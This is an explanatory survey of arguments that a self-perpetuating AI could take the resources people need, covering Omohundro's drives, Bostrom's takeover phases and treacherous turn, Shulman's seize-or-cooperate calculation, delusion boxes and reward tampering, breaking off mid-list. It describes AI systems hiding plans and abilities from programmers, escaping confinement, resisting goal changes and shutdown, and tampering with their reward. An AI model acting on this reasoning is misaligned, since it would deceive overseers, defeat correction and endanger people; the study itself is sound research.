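# How a self-perpetuating AI could take most of the resources people need, and how the path depends on its design

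## What the scenarios claim and the steps they share

A self-perpetuating AI is an AI system, or a population of such systems, that keeps itself running and makes more of itself or of what it runs on, such as computer chips and power stations. A small example would be a program that sells a service online, pays its own server bills and rents more servers with the profit. Some researchers argue that a much larger version could end up holding most of the energy, land, materials and industry that people depend on, and that people could then lose their means of support, their lives or control of their future. Others think that a step in this argument fails, or that it applies only to kinds of machine that nobody has to build.

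*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a badly specified objective or careless deployment can do the same damage as a conscious, hostile AI. Similarly, a town council may build over a meadow because it wants the land, without any ill will toward the skylarks, which have no say in the decision.

### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some result. Carlsmith's (2021) central example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then makes it. The traveller uses a model of how the world works to choose steps that lead to San Francisco. A thermostat also brings about a result, a warm room, but Carlsmith does not count it as an agent because it has no model of the world and makes no plans. Many systems fall somewhere between these two examples.

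An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, someone saving for a house and someone saving for a year abroad might both look for a better-paid job. Many of the scenarios assume that energy, computing power and freedom from interference would be similarly useful to a machine, whatever its final aim. Acquiring such things for that reason is resource-seeking. Much of the literature calls it "power-seeking", which can suggest political ambition. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They mean only that an agent that pursues its goals strongly enough will probably gather resources, keep itself running and fend off interference, because these help with almost any aim.

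A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet an agent's goal. Someone looking for a flat uses a rough one if she gives ten points for a balcony and subtracts one point for every five minutes of commuting. A flat with a balcony and a 25-minute commute then scores five, and one with no balcony and a ten-minute commute scores minus two. Factors missing from the rule don't affect the score, so if she forgot to include damp, the first flat would still win even if it were damp. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that uses a utility function multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each available action, and takes the action with the highest total.

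Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely, much as a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting comes to sit more often. The owner controls when the dog gets a biscuit but not what it learns, which may be to sit whenever anyone asks or only when it can smell a biscuit. Similarly, a reward shapes a system's behaviour but leaves open which goal, if any, the system ends up with, whereas a utility function states a goal. A system is misaligned if it ends up with a goal that its developers or users did not intend.

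Takeover means that AI systems gain control that people can no longer reverse, whether or not people survive. Similarly, if a hired manager acquires most of a family firm's shares, the founders can no longer dismiss the manager, even if they still receive comfortable dividends.

Definitions differ on whether AI systems must seize control. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses "takeover" only for misaligned systems that seize effectively all power, and excludes power that people sell in deals the AI systems largely honour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the wider phrase "loss of control" for any case in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, including cases where people passively gave it up. If a country sold its last power station to an AI-run company at a fair price, that would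 not count as takeover under Redwood Research's definition, but it might well count as loss of control.

### What people need, and three ways of losing it

People need food and the land to grow it, fresh water, breathable air, temperatures their bodies can tolerate, and energy for tasks such as cooking and pumping water. Machines such as data centres need some of the same resources, including electricity, land and a way to remove heat, often with water. They don't need food, and they can run in surroundings that would poison a person.

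Machines can therefore harm people by competing for resources that both use, or by damaging things that only living things use. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario with both. Robots come to do nearly all the work and most of the buying. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it, so food runs short. Pollution in some places also rises to levels that are toxic to people but harmless to machines. Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects, although nobody set out to kill them. How severe such shortages would become depends on how much energy and land there is, and on how fast the machine economy grows.

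Writers on the subject often run together three outcomes that need different arguments.

Disempowerment is the loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki consider it permanent when humanity has lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. People might stay healthy and rich throughout. Handing tasks to machines is not enough to count as disempowerment, because a city that lets software run its traffic lights gives up very little control if it can replace the software next year.

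Impoverishment is the loss of livelihood, when people can no longer obtain the things listed above. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat it as a form of disempowerment. They call disempowerment "relative" when people keep their purchasing power but lose influence over the economy, and "absolute" when people struggle to meet basic needs amid apparent wealth because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The distinction is a good one, but the two conditions would be too different to live in to share a name, so "impoverishment" is the better word for the absolute kind.

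Extinction, the death of every human being, is by far the hardest of the three outcomes to argue for. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An argument for extinction has to explain why scattered and adaptable survivors would fail everywhere. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra also observes that AI systems that wiped out humanity while still depending on human labour would destroy themselves too. They would first have to be self-sufficient, with enough physical industry to keep growing if every human died. Cotra proposes this as a measurable milestone for forecasters. The other two outcomes don't require self-sufficiency.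 In a takeover, for example, AI systems could hold firm control while people still did the physical work.

Extinction could also happen without any earlier period of disempowerment, for example through an engineered plague. Lasting impoverishment without disempowerment is harder to imagine, because people who still controlled their economy would presumably use that control to feed themselves.

### The five steps

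Every version of the scenario needs five things to be true, though each fills them in differently.

1. The system is capable enough. Carlsmith sets the bar at outperforming the best humans in some tasks that confer great power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking or persuasion. Many smaller systems working together could clear it. For Kulveit and colleagues the test is commercial: AI has to be a more competitive choice than a person in almost every role.

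2. The system seeks resources, or something pushes it to. An agent may acquire them as an instrumental goal. A company run by AI may acquire them because rivals that expand would otherwise drive it out of business. Or a person may simply give the order.

3. The system can sustain itself. Chips fail, cables corrode and power stations need parts. As long as people do the repairs, they can threaten to stop, so the system needs either machines that do this work or a reliable hold over the people who do.

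4. Its growth takes what people need. This does not follow from growth alone. An industry that spread over deserts, or one whose controllers put even a modest value on human life, might leave the farms and rivers alone.

5. People do not stop it. They may fail to notice, or fail to agree, or find that the system works against them. Carlsmith compares nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but makes no effort to avoid being cleaned up, with a capable agent that would. In the account that Kulveit and colleagues give, no system needs to resist at all. Firms and governments that hold out against replacing people lose ground to those that do not, and the companies that gain from the change use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in its favour.

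Better-known statements of AI risk cover only part of this list. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) labels possibility, incentives, alignment difficulty, power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe. The first three explain how dangerous systems come to exist and why people would deploy them. The other three run from power-seeking to the loss of human power, which the argument counts as a catastrophe in itself. The argument doesn't depend on who repairs the power stations or what becomes of the farmland. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a severe loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. These conditions don't address the physical questions either. An argument about resources has to answer them, so it must establish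 more than an argument about control.

Vermeer's list deals more with the physical requirements. For AI to cause extinction, it would have to gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep running without people afterwards. Vermeer adds a requirement that is missing from the five steps, an objective to cause extinction, and concludes that none of the extinction scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. But those scenarios were nuclear war, engineered disease and the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases, which are all forms of attack. The team did not study an industry that keeps expanding over farmland. Nobody in Critch and Tsimerman's story of starvation aims for extinction, so Vermeer's requirement seems sound for attacks but doubtful for cases where industry displaces people.

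Because a given route needs all five steps, its probability is a product:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the result is about 3 percent. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, while *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* states them unconditionally. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would be a mistake because the steps are not independent. For example, a system good enough at engineering to pass the capability test is also more likely to be able to maintain a power station. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution against using one formula for every case, since the factors that matter change with the route. A low probability that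 a single scheming machine takes most resources is weak evidence about whether a market full of obedient machines would.

### The designs

How a system comes to satisfy these steps, if it does, depends on how it works. Six designs recur in the literature.

- A fixed-goal machine has a utility function built into it and selects whatever actions score best. The danger lies in what the function omits, since the machine will give that up for the smallest gain in score.
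- A reward-trained system gets its behaviour from reinforcement learning. Its developers know what they rewarded, but they cannot read off from this what the system will pursue in a situation that training never covered.
- A language-model agent is a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous stock of human writing, to which developers have added tools, memory and a task, usually with further reinforcement learning. Much of its goal arrives as an instruction in ordinary words, so a great deal depends on how it interprets them.
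- A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person would, while brain-like designs borrow the brain's general workings without copying anyone. An emulation would start out with human motives, and its owner could run as many copies as the hardware allowed.
- A competing population consists of many AI systems that gain or lose ground according to how well they do against one another. No member needs a plan for takeover, because those that gather more resources come to make up more of the population.
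- A system built not to act as an agent answers questions or makes predictions and pursues no result in the world. Carlsmith notes that many tasks, translation among them, do not seem to need an agent, which raises the question of how much people could get done without one.

A real system can belong under several of these headings. For example, language-model agents have usually been trained partly by reward, and a million of them working for rival firms would also be a competing population.

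The effect of design is easiest to see when the task stays the same. Suppose a country asks AI to run its power grid and keep the power on as cheaply as possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists energy grids among the critical settings where an AI system's access and permissions matter most.

In the first scenario, a fixed-goal machine has a utility function that subtracts a large penalty for every minute a connected household goes without power, and a small one for cost. Each extra reserve power station makes a blackout slightly less likely, so if the blackout penalty is large enough, the machine keeps building them long after any engineer would have stopped. A remote village with an unreliable line lowers the score every winter, and the machine can prevent this by disconnecting the village permanently, because only connected households count. Blackouts might also follow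 if the operators switched the machine off, so plans that keep them away from the switch score better. The concerns here are the formula itself and whether anyone can still correct it once the machine is running.

In another scenario, control of the same grid is divided among a few hundred AI systems that work for generating companies, traders and large customers. Each does what its owner asked. AI-run factories and data centres earn more from a unit of electricity than a household or a farmer with an irrigation pump can afford to pay, so they outbid both and spend the profits on more factories and data centres. The village is still connected to the grid but can no longer afford the electricity. An inspector would find no hidden plan in these systems, and if the government shut one down, its competitors would take over its customers within the week. Fixing the problem would require a rule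 about who gets electricity and at what price, which would work only if the people who needed it still had enough influence to pass and enforce it.

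## The first studies, which assumed a machine with a fixed goal

The fixed-goal machine is the oldest of the six designs. Its main theorists wrote between the 1960s and 2014, before anyone had built a capable language model. They assumed little more than that a machine was very capable and had a goal, and tried to work out what it would do.

### Machines that design better machines

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing as expecting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Turing's wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, described how machines might overtake people. Good (1962) imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage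 more, one that equalled or surpassed the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively from that point.

Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the story into an argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's account of the paper includes that condition, but quotations often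 omit it, as the one on the website organism.earth does.

Good was hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He discusses only what such a machine could do, and he gives no reason to think it would have any goals or take land or energy from anyone.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added the assumption that the machine has a goal. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) listed four drives that self-improving systems would show: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) extended the list and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. A designer who foresees a drive may therefore be able to prevent it.

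The standard example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives it a utility function that rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players.

Such a robot has a reason to improve itself. A faster search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game, so an early improvement is worth more than a late one. But a careless change might accidentally alter the goal and spoil every later game. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the 2008 paper, therefore expects the system to study its own workings closely before editing them. He also expects barriers to fail, because a robot whose engineers blocked access to its code could build a second program to do the improved calculations, or run new software on top of the old. The utility function gives the robot a reason to get round the barrier, but only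 a robot far more capable than its engineers would reliably succeed.

The next drive is to be rational, which here means maximising expected utility. Omohundro relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Omohundro gives the example of someone who violates this by preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, this person drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. If each leg costs $50 in fuel, the person has spent $150 to return to the same place. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies for profit, and Omohundro expects a self-improving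 system to find and remove its own before anyone exploits them.

Once the robot has a utility function, it has a reason to protect that function. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games, and its owner wants to add checkers to the function, which would take half its time. The robot judges the change by its current function, which gives no points for checkers, so it sees a loss of 5,000 wins. Omohundro allows for three exceptions. A function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the machine for the time its stored function equals zero. A function could take up so much storage that deleting a rarely used part is worthwhile. And an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge and show it to an opponent as a deterrent, an idea Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman.

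The robot also needs to keep its internal counter of games won accurate. If its utility function rewards a high number on the counter, the robot can raise the number directly and stop playing chess. Tampering with the counter doesn't help the robot if the function rewards games actually won.

Like the machine running the power grid, the chess robot has reason to protect itself, because it can't win games once it's unplugged. Omohundro extends this to killing a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, since nothing in its function counts against murder. Milder measures include hardening its body, storing data twice and spreading copies across distant places. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to do any of this. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website of the recent AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot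 that avoids a truck on its way to fetch coffee, because a smashed robot can't fetch anything. However, the robot has more reason to protect its goal than to protect itself. If the chess function counted wins by any robot, this one would score higher by letting its owner replace it with a better player.

The last drive is to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so Omohundro expects it to break into computers and rob banks. It may get what it needs from others by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Moving quickly lets it use the resources for longer and keep rivals away from them. To be efficient, a rational system shifts resources between its parts until the last unit given to each part adds the same expected utility. If another hour of computing adds 0.3 wins when spent on openings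 and 0.1 when spent on endgames, the robot moves hours to openings until the two gains are equal. This efficiency would not make a machine with an unlimited goal need less from the rest of the world, because it would put whatever it saved into winning more games.

### Which drives follow from having a utility function

A utility function alone is not enough to produce the drives. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space, the set of positions it examines. That is true of ordinary chess programs, which score positions on a board and have no legal move that acquires money or disables a switch. Omohundro's robot is different because its utility function scores events in the world and its model of the world includes plugs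 and banks.

With those two additions, the reasons for protecting the goal, staying in operation and acquiring resources follow quite directly. An agent with more money can still do everything it could do before, so its best available plan can't get worse. But getting the money can carry risks that outweigh this benefit. For example, if the robot robs a bank, its owner may switch it off. Whether the robot harms people therefore depends on its chances of success and on what its function leaves out.

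The claim that an AI would have a drive toward rational choice needs much more support. If designers build in a utility function, the system has little need of a drive to acquire one. If they don't, someone has to show that the system would acquire one anyway. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, give several reasons for doubt. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation in practice. An agent that could lose money to a clever opponent may rarely meet one, and most people manage well enough even though companies sometimes exploit them with products such as extended warranties. A system with many half-formed values might also avoid becoming a maximiser, because it could permanently lose any value that its new utility function left out. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the argument that an AI would maximise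 expected utility to avoid exploitation.

Armstrong and his co-authors consider it nearly certain that a generic AI could develop the drives, but they question the stronger claim that it very probably would. They point out that many people turn down high-powered careers or avoid improving their reasoning. For the stronger claim to hold, either most advanced AIs would need to have different motives from these people, or these people would need to change if made superintelligent. They find no real evidence for either in Omohundro's paper. They still think the model is useful as a simplified agent, much as supply and demand curves are to economists, because a designer can ask exactly where a real system differs from it.

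### Paperclips and chain reactions

The best-known example of a fixed-goal machine comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which predates Omohundro's papers. A well-meaning team builds a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, but makes a mistake in its goal system. Its top goal becomes making paperclips, and it turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

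Bostrom nevertheless recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal, because he thought such a goal would be stable. He reasoned that a machine whose top goal was friendliness would not choose to become unfriendly, just as a friend who cares about you wants to go on caring about you. This stability would also preserve a badly chosen goal, and Bostrom expected the paperclip machine to resist any attempt to change its goal. He thought people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could protect them from dangers such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

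Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, was more worried about how little time people might have to correct a mistake. He compared self-improvement with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, whose behavior depended on how many further neutrons each neutron produced. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, a series that starts with one improvement ends after an average of about 1,700 (1 ÷ 0.0006). If each leads to 1.0006, the expected number grows until something else stops it. So a very small difference in this ratio could determine whether progress is slow or explosive. The comparison is good evidence that a sudden change is possible, but it doesn't show that the ratio would stay above one after the machine had found the easy improvements.

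Yudkowsky also described how a machine without a body might act. It would need what he called rapid infrastructure, a way to affect the physical world about as fast as it thinks. In his example, the AI gets this by ordering custom molecules from laboratories by post and tricking or paying somebody to mix them, which produces self-replicating nanomachines, perhaps within a week. A machine that gave no weight to people would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies.

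Yudkowsky warned against inferring motives from abilities. The fact that a superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, for example, is no reason to expect a future full of them. Any argument that a machine will seek resources has to be based on its goal. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) set out the wider case on behalf of the Singularity Institute, which existed to reduce the risk of a catastrophic intelligence explosion and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

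*Instrumental Convergence*, a recent restatement of the view from If Anyone Builds It, adds that a superintelligence would prefer plans that are more likely to work. Fast plans are more likely to work because they leave less time for accidents. If a plan has a 1 percent chance of being ruined each year, it has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰). Plans are also more likely to work when other agents make few of the decisions, so the machine would tend to prefer direct control to relying on people.

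### The Superintelligent Will

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis answers a common first reaction to the paperclip story, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to care so much about paperclips. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The thesis covers only what is possible, not how likely engineers are to build a machine with the goal of making paperclips, although Bostrom thinks simple goals would probably be technically easier to install than human ones.

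His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that the same instrumental goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, which an instrumental goal doesn't require. Most people, for example, file a tax return to stay out of trouble.

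Each goal has exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and one that never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit its inconsistent beliefs gains little from making them all consistent. Bostrom finds the case for perfect rationality less convincing than Omohundro does.

Bostrom argues that a machine with no rivals to impress could still have reason to gather more resources once it had enough computers to run on, because advanced technology could turn almost any matter and energy into something useful. He adds that self-reproducing space probes would make distant resources very easy to acquire. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy for extra computers and defences.

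A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit how many resources a machine takes. Suppose a machine's goal is to make 32 paperclips, and after making them it is 99.9 percent sure it has succeeded. If success is worth one point, another inspection that raises this to 99.99 percent would add 0.0009 points to its expected score. Because that is still a gain, the machine keeps inspecting and acquires whatever it needs for better inspections. Bostrom adds the conditions that using resources doesn't meaningfully lower the machine's score and that no other action would score higher. The first condition matters because deducting 0.001 points per inspection would stop the machine at this stage.

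Bostrom also considers a machine that cares less about the future than the present. Say that a probe launched in year *t* costs *C* and brings back resources worth *R* after a further *d* years, and that the machine discounts the future at a rate *r*. Seen from today, the launch is worthwhile if

R × e^(−r(t + d)) > C × e^(−rt), which simplifies to R × e^(−rd) > C.

If a probe is worth sending today, an identical one will be worth sending in a hundred million years, so discounting the future need not make the machine stop expanding. But a high discount rate can prevent it from starting. At 5 percent a year, a probe whose returns take a century to arrive would have to bring back about 148 times the resources spent on it to be worth sending.

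Much of this applies to what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. Expansion may not be worth the effort for a machine that can't easily gather and use resources, or one whose competitors have already taken what is within reach. Bostrom says that uncertainty about powerful rivals complicates the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands.

### The takeover sequence in Superintelligence

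Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts these pieces in order. Its takeover scenario has four phases.

In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. It needs their help at first but gradually does more of the work itself.

The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, as in Good's argument. By the end it surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and earning money.

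In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan. Because the programmers could still stop it, it behaves helpfully and hides both the plan and the extent of its abilities. If they have kept it off the internet, it persuades someone to connect it or finds a flaw in its confinement. It then gathers computing power, information and money. Bostrom calls the eventual change of behaviour a "treacherous turn". A machine hiding such a plan would behave the same way as one that means well while both were weak, so good behaviour then would be poor evidence of good intentions.

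The overt implementation phase starts when the AI no longer needs secrecy. The AI may attack people directly to remove any opposition. Or it may cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers within days or weeks, in which case people die because they have lost their habitat.

Bostrom calls the building programme "infrastructure profusion". A machine turns much of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal, and so destroys most of what people could have made of the future. The goal can sound harmless. A machine that has to settle a difficult mathematical conjecture could convert the solar system into computers to do it. One that has to make exactly a million paperclips could run into the problem described above, because it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Telling it to accept any result that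 is good enough would allow it to stop, but it could still build an enormous factory, since that would also produce enough paperclips.

The sequence depends heavily on how fast the second phase goes. If improvement took decades, rival developers could catch up and the programmers would have many chances to notice something wrong. Bostrom thought a fast transition was likely enough that the leading project could well gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. From this and his two theses, he argued that existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, might well be the default outcome. Others have since tried to use theorems to support the step from having goals to seeking resources, while critics such as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow have examined it with decision theory.

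### When cooperation pays better than seizure

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly but not confidently overpower humanity. Such an AI might lose a fight, so it has to compare fighting with what it could get peacefully, whereas an AI that is sure to win loses little by fighting. A lower chance of success therefore makes a takeover attempt less attractive to the AI as well as less likely to work.

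For a simple version of the choice, suppose that people offer an AI a guaranteed 1 percent of all resources. If it tries to seize everything, it gets 100 percent with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Write U(x) for the utility it gets from a share x, and set U(0) = 0 and U(100%) = 1. The expected utility of seizing is then *p*, so the AI does better by seizing when

p > U(1%).

For an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, as a paperclip maximiser roughly would, U(1%) is 0.01, so it should try to seize everything if its chance of success is above 1 percent. If an AI instead gets 90 percent of its possible satisfaction from the first 1 percent of resources, U(1%) is 0.9, and it should cooperate unless its chance of success is above 90 percent. Both AIs want more resources, so both have the instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, but only the first would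 try to seize everything when it is likely to fail.

Raising the offer helps keep the proportional AI peaceful, but if it has a 40 percent chance of winning, people would have to offer it at least 40 percent of everything. Shulman suggests that if developers can't make AI robustly safe, they could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

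The calculation assumes that the AI chooses only once and that the offer is honest. If the AI doubts that people will keep their promise, the offer is worth less to it. If failure would still leave the AI with something, it needs a lower chance of success to justify an attempt. An AI that would keep half its possible satisfaction after a failed attempt should try to seize control at any chance above 80 percent, since (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. An AI can also wait. If it needs a 90 percent chance and has 50 percent this year, it may cooperate sincerely now and attack when its chance reaches 95 percent. An arrangement that is safe today may therefore fail as the AI grows stronger, as happens between Bostrom's third and fourth phases.

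### The assumptions, and the designs that drop them

The fixed-goal scenario assumes a goal that is never finished, because it calls for ever more of something, such as paperclips, or for ever greater certainty. Language-model agents usually get tasks that end, such as booking a flight within a budget, so the assumption often fails for their tasks, though training might leave them with other aims. Whether it holds for brain emulations is less clear. Bostrom thinks an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it came from, and he observes that people commonly seek far more than they need to live.

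It also assumes that the goal stays the same while the machine becomes far more capable. Developers of a reward-trained system never write its goal down, and further training can change it. The system might come to protect whatever goal it had at some point, but showing this would require evidence that it had a definite goal and knew that training could change it.

A long horizon also matters, because a power station that takes three years to build is useless to a system that cares only about the next hour. Designers of reward-trained systems and language-model agents can limit training to short tasks, but commercial users have good reasons to want agents that work on longer ones.

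Competing populations of AI systems depart most from the assumption that one system has a large lead over its rivals. Several hundred systems with similar abilities would have to bargain with one another or fight, and none could carry out Bostrom's sequence alone. They could still outbid people for electricity, as in the power-grid example. Systems built not to act as agents depart even further from the early studies because they are designed without a goal. Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to them unless a goal appears during training or someone makes the system part of an agent.

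Two catalogues of AI risks published in 2018 went well beyond the paperclip machine. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe without a decisive lead, using a "major strategic advantage" too small for world domination. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sort several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI has become. In some of them, the catastrophe comes before the AI begins to improve itself.

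## Systems trained by reward, from abstract learners to language-model agents

Nobody writes down the goal of a system trained by reward, as somebody did for the paperclip machine. Suppose the operators of a power grid reward an AI system each day according to how few blackouts their meters record. A system whose goal is to keep the power on will earn a high reward, and so will one whose goal is only to keep the recorded number low. As long as the meters work and nobody can tamper with them, the two systems behave alike, so the operators can't tell which one they have.

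Theorists first studied this problem in idealised learners, whose best action they could work out mathematically. Later writers applied it to language models.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would feed themselves false good news. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. With such a box, the grid system could make every meter read zero. The agents are all versions of AIXI, a mathematical model of a learner that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a perfect reasoner would do. The four agents have different aims:

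- The reinforcement-learning agent collects reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation.
- The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to get there sooner.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many explanations of the world as it can.

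Ring and Orseau argue that only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. The reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to set its reward to 1. The goal-seeking agent would show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success, and the prediction-seeking agent would show itself something perfectly predictable.

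The reinforcement-learning agent first has to be fairly confident that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and *r* the average reward the agent would earn in that case without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), because the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

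P > Pr + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1 ÷ (2 − r).

An agent that averages 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is 67 percent sure, and one that averages 0.9 by the time it is 91 percent sure.

Ring and Orseau considered agents whose code the environment can change. Such an agent can give itself the maximum reward and still lose the program that does so. In a simplified case, they found that the best strategy for the reinforcement-learning agent is exactly the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still see everything else, so it can watch for threats. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its view of the world to fool itself, so it might first look for safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. These findings don't show that the agents would need many resources, since keeping a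 program intact might take very little.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes to avoid the problem by defining the agent's utility over its model of the world. Such an agent would judge the delusion box by what happens to the grid, so it would give a low score to a dark city with perfect meter readings. The agent needs an accurate model, but an agent without one would also make more basic mistakes, such as misidentifying dangerous objects. The proposal suits designers who can write the utility function themselves. When the goal comes from training instead, the agent has to work out where its reward comes from.

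### The six assumptions of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward and then compete with people for energy. Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. The box removes the usual worry that the reward measures the wrong thing.

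Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced. In the "distal" explanation, its reward is the number on the box, and an agent that believes this will try to improve the world. In the "proximal" one, its reward is the number the camera sees, and an agent that believes this will try to control what reaches the camera. Cohen makes six assumptions about what happens next.

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen thinks many valuable jobs require this, just as someone playing an unfamiliar video game has to work out what scores points. A system with one narrow job might do without it.

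2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it investigates when the answer is worth the effort. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

3. The agent doesn't start out heavily biased towards the distal explanation. This assumption probably fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than an explanation involving a planet with a computer on it.

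4. Experiments are cheap. For example, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would follow the paper, which would rule out the distal explanation.

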